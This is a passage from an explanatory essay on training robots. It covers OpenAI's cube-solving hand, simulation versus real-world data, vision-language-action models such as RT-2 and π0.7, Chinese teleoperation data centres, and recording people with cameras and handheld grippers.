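In earlier work they had chosen the ranges by hand, which took months of adjustment. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single simulated world and widens the ranges as the policy improves. Suppose the simulator draws values for gravity between 9 and 10 metres per second squared. Now and then the program sets gravity to exactly 10, draws everything else as usual and records how well the policy does. The upper limit rises if the average result is good enough and falls if it is bad. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14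 and the cube's weight from 36 to 158 grams.

The clearest comparison came from a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. Two policies trained for 14 days with the same settings, except that one used ranges chosen by hand and the other used ranges set automatically. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes out of 50 compared with 40.5. On the real hand it did much worse, averaging 2.7 compared with 13.3.

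OpenAI trained the cube policy for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy got about 13,000 years of simulated practice, roughly 140,000 times as much as Rudin and colleagues later used for walking on stairs. As with OpenAI Five, some of that practice went into versions that OpenAI was still changing, so training the final version from scratch might have taken much less.

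To test the policies, the team used one fixed scramble of 43 steps, 26 turns and 17 flips, and gave each policy ten attempts.

| How the policy was trained | Average steps completed | Reached half the scramble | Completed the scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
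| Automatic ranges, the best policy | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The best policy, with cameras alone reading the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it. Almost every real scramble needs fewer than 26 turns, so the last column is close to a worst case. Its 20% success rate comes from only ten attempts, two of which succeeded. If every step were equally likely to fail, these results would mean that the best policy succeeded at 96% to 98% of steps. Even at that rate, most attempts would fail at some point in 43 steps.

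The policy could also adapt while it was working. Its network has a memory, and in simulation its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the team erased the memory halfway through, the policy slowed down again. A second small network, given only this memory, correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. The policy had learned to infer hidden conditions as a student policy does, but without a teacher. This probably explains why it could still turn the cube's faces when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together.

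### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after it published the cube results, according to a spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The spokesperson said other approaches, such as RL with human feedback, were leading to faster progress. Zaremba made the decision public the following year in *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent.

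Zaremba said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever there was plenty of data, and that a lack of it was ultimately "holding us back in case of robotics". He meant data for pretraining, like the text used to train GPT-3. The team had just generated 13,000 years of practice, but all of it was with one hand and one cube. The team had expected to go very far with RL and data it generated itself, but Zaremba now thought that pretraining offered "100X cheaper IQ points".

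He didn't regard the hand as a failure, and said a robotics company should probably have continued the work. If he were starting one, he would hire people to operate robots, collect a million recordings and train a model to copy them. He also thought that robots might need powerful video models first, and that these would take far more computing than text models did. The simulator had supplied as much practice as OpenAI could pay for, but the company's head of robotics concluded that something else was the bottleneck.

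VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that OpenAI might develop more capable general systems from language and code and then apply them to robots. That is roughly what happened, though not directly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and partnered with the humanoid robot company Figure, which ended the partnership in February 2025. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers still expected to build robot control on video models such as Sora, much as Zaremba had proposed.

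In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. About a week later, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). By November, OpenAI had again disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to its main research group. This came 166 days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the team (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*).

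OpenAI says the change is meant to speed up its work on robots, and it still aims to show its own humanoid in 2027. Altman has said that a humanoid's "brain" is harder to make than its body (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*). The company was also losing billions of dollars a quarter and cutting side projects, so its reasons were financial as well as scientific. It also still wanted data from real machines. *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (虎嗅, 2026) found 27 robotics jobs on OpenAI's website that September, some of them for running a large, permanent operation to record real robots.

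### Why hands are harder than legs

A walking robot touches the ground at only a few points, usually its feet, so Rudin and colleagues could leave most of the robot's shape out of the contact calculations. When a robot hand turns a cube, several fingers slide and roll on the cube at once, and the cube's own pieces press against each other. A small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the cube turns or slips, so approximations in the physics engine matter more than they do for walking.

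The number of contacts can't be the whole explanation, though. When ANYmal gets up from a fall, its legs and body touch the ground and each other in many places, yet the policy for getting up worked on the real robot on the first try. The consequences of a mistake probably matter just as much. If ANYmal slips while getting up, it can try again, whereas the hand has failed once it drops the cube.

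Training robot hands in simulation is also harder because laundry, cables and food change shape when a robot touches them, while the floors and stairs that robots walk on are mostly rigid. Newer engines such as Newton can simulate cloth, but someone still has to find settings that make the simulated cloth behave like a particular real object, such as a wet towel.

Legged robots also get a simple sense of touch from their motors. Hwangbo and colleagues found that their walking policy needed a short history of joint movements to learn at all, and they think this is because the policy can use the history to detect when a foot has landed. OpenAI's hand policy received the positions of the fingertips and the cube but no pressure readings. Cameras are a poor replacement for touch sensing because the fingers hide the parts of the object they touch.

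For walking, the reward is fairly easy to write. One of the main terms that Rudin and colleagues used is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^* - v \rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ is the actual one. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second earns the full amount if it does so, 37% of it at half that speed and 2% if it stands still. Of the eight other terms, two reward turning at the commanded rate and taking longer steps, and the rest penalise things like collisions and jerky movements. The same reward worked on every kind of ground, and the team needed only small changes to train other four-legged robots in simulation.

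The reward for the cube task was also simple. The policy earned points for moving the cube closer to the target position and 5 more for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube. The hand's limits therefore did not come from a badly stated reward. Stating the reward becomes a problem for housework, because every chore needs its own and it is hard to write a formula for a neatly folded shirt or a clean pan.

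Every chore also needs its own simulated scene. A short program can produce endless staircases by changing the height of the steps, but a kitchen cupboard needs hinges that move properly and the shape, weight and friction of every cup inside. OpenAI's researchers had trouble with even one plastic cube. NVIDIA is trying to automate this work. Docca describes a system called GRAIL that generates objects and complete scenes for humanoid robots to practise in.

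### Robot hands and arms in 2026

Docca reports that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. These tasks suit simulation because gears are rigid, their exact shapes are known, and it is easy to check whether a part is in place. NVIDIA makes both the simulators and the chips they run on, so it has a financial interest in promoting simulation.

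NVIDIA's ASPIRE system lets robots practice in simulation without millions of random attempts. A language model writes a program to control the robot, runs it, and checks the record of any failure for the cause, such as a bad grip or a position the arm can't reach. It then corrects the program and saves what worked to use in later tasks. With GPT-6 Astra as its model, ASPIRE succeeded in 99% of attempts on 80 simulated tasks from one collection and 100% on nine simulated tasks from two others, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

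Success rates on real robots are much lower. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a pair of real arms and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The difference between 99% and 41% isn't all due to the reality gap, because the tasks and the control software differ too. But near-perfect scores in a simulator are a poor guide to how well a robot will do on real tabletop tasks.

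The pattern of failures broadly fits the explanation above. Models built for robots tend to manage simple grasping and placing but do much worse with complicated contact, tools and soft objects. 虎嗅 reports that GPT-6 was good at coarser tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and force.

The speed of recent progress is harder to explain this way. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, although no model had managed the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot policies, finds no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026 and then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds in three months. The two highest-ranked systems in its index are now general language models. The models improved in those months while cloth remained as hard to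 simulate, which suggests that a lack of pretrained knowledge had limited robot hands more than the quality of simulators had, as Zaremba concluded in 2021.

Simulation may remain important for training the fast systems that control a robot's movements. Large models are too slow to correct a slipping grip many times a second, and 虎嗅 infers from OpenAI's job advertisements that the company plans to have a general model decide what to do while a faster system controls the motors. *ANYmal Parkour* similarly uses one network to choose among skills that other networks carry out, and those skills were learned in simulation.

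## Recording robots at work: from Google's robot arms to data-collection centres

When Zaremba called for a million robot recordings in 2021, Google had already been gathering data from real robot arms for five years. By mid-2026 China alone had more than 70 centres where people steer robots through chores all day. More recordings have improved robots, but some of the largest gains came from making better use of existing recordings.

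### What one recording contains

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot with hand controls while a computer records its movements. Some operators move a copy of the robot's arms, and the real arms follow. Others use virtual-reality equipment.

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how a recording becomes training data for ordinary imitation learning. Each example covers one moment: the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and the movement the operator made next. The model receives the images and joint positions and predicts the movement, and training adjusts the model to reduce its error.

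The start-up Physical Intelligence uses a fuller version. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) give their model images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and up to six frames of history from each. The model also receives the joint positions, an instruction such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". The right answer is the next 50 commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots.

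An hour of recording at 50 commands a second contains 180,000 such moments. But neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so a model learns far less from the hour than it would from 180,000 separate examples.

The recordings also need instructions to go with them. For the LingBot-VLA model, described in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), people cut the videos into single actions and removed the still frames at either end. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then described each clip.

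### One robot, one person, real time

Teleoperated recordings match what the robot can physically do, because the robot itself performs the movements. But each recording requires a robot and a person for as long as it lasts. The simulated ANYmals described earlier got 34 days of walking practice in under 20 minutes. An operator who gets four usable hours out of a shift would need about 200 shifts to record that much.

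The work is also repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports that a teleoperator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. For the tasks that Wu and colleagues used to test LingBot-VLA, operators had to put the objects in new positions before every recording, so that the model couldn't memorise where they were.

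Many recordings are discarded. Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy, and that only a fraction of what they record is useful. Wu and colleagues collected 150 recordings per task and kept the best 130. Fu Jinlong, who leads a team of ten operators in Beijing, reports a much higher loss in *超70所“学校”，还教不会端盘子？* (2026), an article about training centres in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊. He says a skilled operator who works eight to ten hours often produces usable data for only a third to a half of that time.

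The data that remains may still suit only one kind of robot. When Wu and colleagues compared LingBot-VLA with other models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 did much worse than Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on two of the four robots and somewhat worse on a third. On the fourth, the Galaxea R1Pro, both scored about 14%. GR00T had previously been trained on a lot of data from that robot.

### Google's arms, and the shared collections that followed

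Letting a robot try things by itself avoids the need to pay an operator. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues placed between 6 and 14 of Google's robot arms in front of bins of household objects. In two months the arms made over 800,000 attempts to pick something up, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 per arm per day. People only had to change the objects and switch the system on.

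The arms began by moving at random, which resulted in a successful grasp 10% to 30% of the time. After each attempt, the robot checked whether its fingers had failed to close fully, a sign that something was between them. It also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding, and compared the pictures. A neural network learned from these results to predict how likely a movement was to lead to a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the program scored 64 random candidates with the network, kept the best six, drew 64 more like them and repeated the process once. It did this two to five times a second, so it could correct the movement as the gripper travelled.

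More data helped. Levine and colleagues trained the network on different shares of the recorded attempts, then had the arm clear bins of unfamiliar objects. The arm failed on 47.5% of its first 30 attempts with the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. A hand-designed system failed on 50.8%. The later data was also better, because by then the network was choosing many of the movements and succeeding more often, so quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

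The fingers wore down unevenly over the two months, which happened to add useful variety. But Levine and colleagues didn't expect their method to work on shelves or on a very different robot. Google's QT-Opt (2018) then applied Q-learning to about 580,000 attempts and picked up new objects 96% of the time. The two tests used different objects, but a better result from fewer attempts suggests that the learning algorithm had limited the arms at least as much as the data had.

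Grasping is unusually suited to this approach because random attempts often work and a robot can check the result. Random movements will almost never complete a task like folding a shirt, so Google switched to teleoperation for RT-1 (2022). Over 17 months, operators used 13 robots to record about 130,000 attempts at more than 700 instructions. The model trained on this data carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and a smaller share of new ones.

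No single laboratory could easily repeat that, so researchers began to share data. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and models trained on the mixture often did better than models trained on one robot's data. For DROID (2024), laboratories on three continents all used the same robot arm. In a year, 50 people recorded 76,000 attempts in 564 scenes, which came to only 350 hours, or seven hours per person.

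### Adding knowledge from the web

A robot trained only on such recordings has no information about objects that aren't in them. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a vision-language model trained on text and images from the web, and is then trained on robot recordings to output movements. The recordings show how to reach for a cup, and the model has already learned from the web what a cup looks like and what people mean by "the thing I drink from".

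Google's RT-2, released in July 2023, controlled robots by writing their movements as text. Google divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, and the model output the step numbers as it would output words. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's importance for robotics with GPT-3's for language models.

RT-2 used the same robot recordings as RT-1, so comparing the two comes close to testing what RT-1 lacked. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, success rose from 32% to 62%. RT-2 was also a far bigger model, but size alone can't explain the gain, because a large version without the web training did very badly. A lack of pretrained knowledge had therefore been a bottleneck for understanding instructions and recognising things. But the web training didn't teach RT-2 any movements that weren't in the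 robot recordings.

### How the π0 models produce movements

Physical Intelligence released its first general model, π0, in October 2024. π0 and its successors are also VLAs, but a second, smaller network produces the movements as continuous numbers. In π0.7, the company's latest named model, the main network came from Google's Gemma 3 and has 4 billion adjustable numbers, while the movement network, or "action expert", has 860 million.

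The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Take a recorded sequence of commands $A$ and a random sequence $\epsilon$, and mix them in some proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_s = sA + (1-s)\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture, along with the main network's representation of the images and instruction, and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the random sequence to the recorded one. Suppose the recorded command for one joint is 0.8, the random number is −0.2 and $s$ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.3, and the correct prediction is 1.0. When the robot runs, the network starts from random numbers and moves them in the predicted direction, a fifth of the way at a time, until they form a usable movement.

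Flow matching is roundabout, but it solves a common problem with imitation. If half the operators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average movement will drive the hand into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starting points lead the hand to the left and others to the right.

Ai and colleagues also prevent corrections to the action expert from changing the main network, which helps the network keep what it learned from the web. Their robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before it gets new ones. Committing to several actions at a time is one of the remedies for drift that Simchowitz and colleagues found.

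π0.5, from April 2025, could tidy a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen. It learned from a mixture of sources, and according to *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain*, this breadth came at the cost of precision and dexterity.

### Learning from the robot's own practice

For the next version, π\*0.6, from November 2025, Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning on real robots. In the company's example, a robot that picks up an espresso machine's coffee holder badly may struggle several seconds later to fit it into the machine. The training method has to trace the failure back to the grip, the same problem of late rewards that Atari agents face. The company produced a set of specialist models, each fine-tuned for a task such as making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes.

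π0.7, from April 2026, is a single model that matches those specialists without any extra training for each task, and it folds laundry and builds boxes faster. It learned partly by imitating recordings of the specialists at work. More generally, its training data includes runs by earlier models, failures and clumsy demonstrations, all of which robotics teams have usually thrown away.

A model that learns by imitation normally gets worse when its training data includes bad examples. Ai and colleagues avoid this by labelling each recording with how long the task took and a quality score from 1 to 5, and by marking the stretches where the robot made a mistake. The model learns to tell poor work from good, so when the robot is working, they can prompt it for a fast run of quality 5 with no mistakes.

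They tested this on laundry by ranking the human recordings and training separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as the amount of data grew, even though its average quality fell, while adding the poorer recordings could make a model trained without labels worse. So part of the apparent shortage of good robot data was a shortage of labels, which cost much less than new recordings.

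The variety of tasks also mattered. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks badly hurt performance on new tasks, much more than removing a random 20% did.

π0.7 can also carry some skills from one robot to another. None of the company's laundry recordings came from a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e, but the model folded shirts with them 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who also hadn't folded shirts with these arms before, managed 80.6%. The model used a different grip from the one in its recordings, better suited to the larger arms. This weakens the claim that robot data is useful only for the body that produced it, at least for arms that both end in simple two-finger grippers.

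In another test, a person talked the robot step by step through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The team then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did the job about as well as it had with the person's help. Nobody had to teleoperate it. Similar appliances appeared elsewhere in the data, and Ai and colleagues admit that the amount of data makes it hard to tell which tasks are truly new. They put the success rate at over 90% on many familiar tasks and at 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

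Robots still need separate practice for precise work. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but hard to line up quickly with a tiny screw. The company reports that a few hours of reinforcement learning on the real robot speeds up such steps. In October it also began letting other companies train its models on their own data, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The early users, whose machines range from kitchen robots to a wheel loader, all settled into the same routine of recording demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to choose what to record next. After four days, one company had its robot smoothing the edges of spacers, parts used to build that same kind of robot. Physical Intelligence chose which successes to report, but they suggest that a good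 general model greatly reduces how much new data each job needs.

### From 3,000 hours to 20,000

LingBot-VLA provides a more direct test of how additional hours of data affect performance. The Chinese company Robbyant trained versions of the model on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperated data, recorded on nine kinds of two-armed robot. The average success rate on 25 real tasks rose with the amount of data and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend was similar on each of the three robots tested. At four usable hours per shift, the extra 17,000 hours would take about 4,250 shifts to record.

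However, the final success rates are low. Wu and colleagues compared four models on 100 tasks after training each model on another 130 recordings per task.

| Model | Tasks completed on real robots | Average progress through a task |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| LingBot-VLA | 16.9% | 35.2% |

Even the best model succeeded only one time in six. The tasks were deliberately hard and varied, and about half of their action types were not among the 100 most common in LingBot-VLA's training data. The same model succeeded more than 86% of the time on different tasks in a simulated benchmark, so simulated results again poorly predicted real-world performance.

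LingBot-VLA's advantage over π0.5 can't be credited to its 20,000 hours alone, because the models also differ in design. Adding depth information, for example, raised LingBot-VLA's average from 16.2% to 16.9%. The comparison between its smaller and larger datasets is better evidence for collecting more, but a trend that is still rising at 17% gives little indication of how many hours a robot would need to reach 90%. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model already trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

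### The price of a millimetre

For precise work, more of the same data may hardly help at all. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained over 100 policies on simulated tasks, such as putting a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance between the two. They found that the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate fits

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

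Here $P$ is the clearance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is a limit the system can't get past with any amount of data. As the clearance approaches $c$, the fraction grows without bound, and $N$ grows faster than exponentially. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. Assuming base-2 logarithms, which make the paper's separate fits agree, the fitted constants give roughly the following numbers.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
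|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The largest numbers, such as 28 million, shouldn't be taken literally, because they are extrapolated from training sets of roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. But even 300,000 is more demonstrations than anyone will record for putting one peg into one hole.

Changing the system worked much better. Removing the camera from the robot's wrist raised the limit from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm, while changing the program that generated the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original program realigned the peg twice before pushing it in. It almost always succeeded at 5 mm, but its demonstrations were harder to learn from because a peg hovering over a hole looked much the same whether the next step was to adjust it again or push. The new program pushed the peg straight in. It failed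 about half the time at 5 mm, and the team kept only the successful demonstrations.

All of this took place in a simulator, with policies that learned only by imitation. The gains that Physical Intelligence reports from a few hours of practice suggest that reinforcement learning follows a different rule.

### China's collection centres

Recording robots at work has become an industry in China. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted more than 70 robot training centres in use at the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction. Some contain full-size copies of homes, shops and factory lines.

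One of the larger data-collection centres, at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, has about 150 robots of 40 different designs. It has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to customers, according to Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. If Fu's estimate of usable time applies there too, those hours took between 6,000 and 11,000 shifts. The centre says over 95% of its data meets the required standard. That figure probably covers the data after sorting, since Fu's covers a whole day's recording.

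Data-collection centres have to pay for robots as well as wages. The industry analyst Georg Stieler estimates that 50% to 70% of the humanoid robots built in 2026 may go to these centres, which would make producing training data their main use for now.

Standards have become stricter. Fu told the magazine that an operator used to be able to miss an object and try again without spoiling the recording, but now a single hesitation or wobble ruins it. Xu and colleagues' results give some support for the stricter standard, because hesitant demonstrations were harder to learn from. Ai and colleagues' results suggest instead that the failed grasp would have been worth keeping if it had been labelled.

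Progress on a single task can also be slow. Fu can fold a cardboard box in two or three minutes, but teaching the robot to do it took 14 hours of recording. There were so many errors that Fu began to doubt the robot could learn. A model folded a box by itself seven months after the recording began.

Analysts quoted by Zhang complain that the industry has no common standards and that its data is fragmented. Demand also changes quickly. The co-founder of one data company says that customers once accepted recordings from simple arms with grippers, but now want whole-body movement and dexterous hands, and even specify the size of the hand. A centre can therefore collect a lot of data that nobody wants two years later, unless models get better at transferring skills between robot bodies.

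China has about 500,000 hours of suitable real-world data, by one industry estimate, while commercial robots are said to need tens of millions. Such targets are little more than guesses. Peng Pai, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, says people often derive them from the amount of text that language models needed, and that nobody can yet disprove them.

At Fu's rate of usable time, 10,000 robots each working one shift a day could reach a target of 10 million hours in roughly 200 to 370 days. This would be very expensive but would require no scientific breakthrough. It is less certain that the data would produce a useful robot. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, says that many models succeed almost every time when trained on enough recordings of one fixed scene, but their success falls sharply when the object or surroundings change slightly. He blames the models more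 than the amount of data.

To avoid depending on robot recordings alone, the Beijing centre is already collecting data without robots, and nearly 100 of its recording devices have no robot attached. Xia Hualin, who runs the centre's training base, describes a pyramid of data with recordings from real robots at the top, simulation in the middle, and videos of people and other recordings made without a robot at the bottom. Data gets more expensive towards the top.

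## Recording people instead of robots

In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that at the current pace it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as language models had. At the time, most robot data came from people controlling robots remotely. Since then several companies have trained robots largely on recordings of people who wear cameras or hold grippers while they work. The largest collection has passed a million hours.

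### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, which many operators working in parallel took most of a year to make. At that rate, collecting a robot training set the size of ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years.

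Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the estimate and doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to rebuild for text. An English token averages about 0.75 words. At 238 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, and with 8,766 hours in a year, getting through Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{238 \times 60 \times 8{,}766} \approx 90{,}000 \text{ years}$$

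with no breaks for sleep. On the same scale, 100,000 hours of robot recordings last about 11 years, so the shortfall is nearly 8,000-fold.

The forecast is weaker than the comparison because it assumes that collection never speeds up. In November 2025 the robotics start-up Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). Nine months later Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of video of people, or about 114 years. If a collection of that size doubled every year, it would pass 90,000 years within a decade, though the last few doublings would be expensive.

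### Reading time and robot time

An hour of reading and an hour of robot recording may not be comparable. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens, while an hour of robot recording at 50 commands a second has 180,000 movements to predict. If we count predictions instead of hours, 100,000 hours of recordings give 18 billion examples, and the shortfall drops to about 800-fold. This probably understates the shortfall, because the recordings are much more repetitive than text.

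A 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience of every kind, and can fold laundry and change a light bulb. Nobody has read for 90,000 years. That figure describes how much text one training method uses, and there is no particular reason why robots should need the same amount. The gap shows that robot data is scarce, but not how much would be enough. Robots might need less, since their models can start with knowledge from the web. Goldberg expects them to need more, and argues in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that training robots is much more complex than training language models.

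### Will data solve robotics?

*Science Robotics* published Goldberg's editorial alongside a debate he had moderated that May at a robotics conference in Atlanta. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for the data side, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Rus argued that equations work well in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down a first-principles model of folding laundry. If she is right, a shortage of data is a reason to collect more, because equations don't work for these tasks.

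As evidence, Tedrake cited a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of many tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Aude Billard countered that real-world data is scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling worried about systems that work and then suddenly fail. Tedrake thought robotics would probably need both data and models.

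The amount of recording needed depends largely on how well skills carry over from one task to another. If learning to recover a slipping apple also helps a robot with a slipping plate, the robot may need far fewer hours of recordings than a list of all human chores would suggest. But if every chore needs its own recordings, even 100,000 years of them could leave some chores uncovered.

Goldberg accepts that models trained on huge amounts of data will win eventually, but he disagrees about how to get there. He wants companies to build robots that are useful now, using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering: geometry, physics and modules that engineers can test separately, with learning where it helps. Customers pay for the robots' work, and the robots record data while doing it. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the package sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines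 collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages.

That is about 193,000 hours, more than most of the collections described below, and customers paid for the work that produced it. But the data repeats one short task, averaging seven seconds per package, and a robot won't learn to fold a shirt from it. Goldberg proposes expanding into neighbouring skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which is a sound business plan but adds variety slowly.

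He is also sceptical of ordinary video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but precise finger movements in three dimensions are very hard to recover from a flat picture. Purpose-made recordings avoid part of this problem because the person recording can carry equipment that tracks the movement.

### Handheld grippers and head cameras

In one method, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person does a chore while holding a robot-style gripper with a camera attached. The camera records roughly what a camera on a robot's wrist would, and the path and opening of the gripper can serve as commands for a robot with similar fingers. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's robotics team used over 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor places. Generalist uses a similar method, with wearable pincers called "data hands", according to *From folding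 boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

To turn the recordings into robot actions, Xiaomi's team express each target position relative to the gripper's current position, and align the coordinate axes of every gripper and robot. "Ten centimetres forward" is then the same set of numbers for a person's gripper and for any of the robots, and each robot's software calculates the joint movements needed to get there.

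The other method leaves the hands free and puts a camera on the head. Software then has to work out what the hands did. In Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, it estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were. Combining the two gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room, $W_t$, and the training data uses the change since the start of the movement:

$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t$$

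If a person pushes a cup 5 cm forward while turning their head to the left, the hand drifts to the right in the video, but $\Delta W_t$ is still 5 cm forward. A second program then finds the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the 21 points without bending any joint too far.

When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements alone, without the finger data, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Matching only the fingertips worked better on some tasks, but small errors could produce finger positions that made no physical sense.

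The video and joint angles don't include force or touch. A hand around a cup looks much the same whether it is squeezing or barely holding on. Rus's team at MIT records fingertip pressure with sensors worn by volunteers in a test kitchen, but this would be much harder to do in thousands of homes. The person making a recording can still feel the object, while teleoperators often can't, and Generalist argues that this is why its recordings show faster and more fluid movements than teleoperation does.

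The estimated hand positions are also noisy. Zheng and colleagues mixed in 829 hours from EgoDex, a dataset that people recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *UniWAM*. Human recordings train the parts of their model that describe movements in words and predict future images, but only robot recordings train the part that outputs movements.

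### Who makes the recordings

The people in these recordings do a wide range of jobs. About 20% of the head-camera video in EgoScale comes from retail and consumer goods, 12% from fashion, 11.5% from repair services and only 9.5% from homes. Flower shops, electronics repairers and woodworking shops are among the most common settings. Generalist works with several outside data suppliers and has sent thousands of its devices around the world. Dyna Robotics also buys data from partners.

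Companies publish little about the terms of this work. Generalist and Dyna Robotics disclosed neither wages nor a cost per hour when they announced their models. EgoScale's acknowledgements name the 13 people who operated its robots but none of the people who wore the cameras.

Wages are probably the main cost of recording people, and equipment a small one. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions an open design for a head-mounted recorder with less than $200 of parts, or under 20 cents an hour if it lasts 1,000 hours. Labelling also takes little labour now. Xiaomi's team had a vision-language model describe all 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

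Suppose, for illustration, that a usable hour costs $10. A million hours would then cost $10 million, and the full 90,000 years, or about 790 million hours, would cost $7.9 billion. Recording them would take roughly 400,000 people a year of full-time work. That is a huge undertaking, but with enough money and organisation it would take far less than 100,000 years. Applying Goldberg's plan to people instead of robots, by having them wear cameras during their ordinary jobs, could cost less because employers already pay for those hours.

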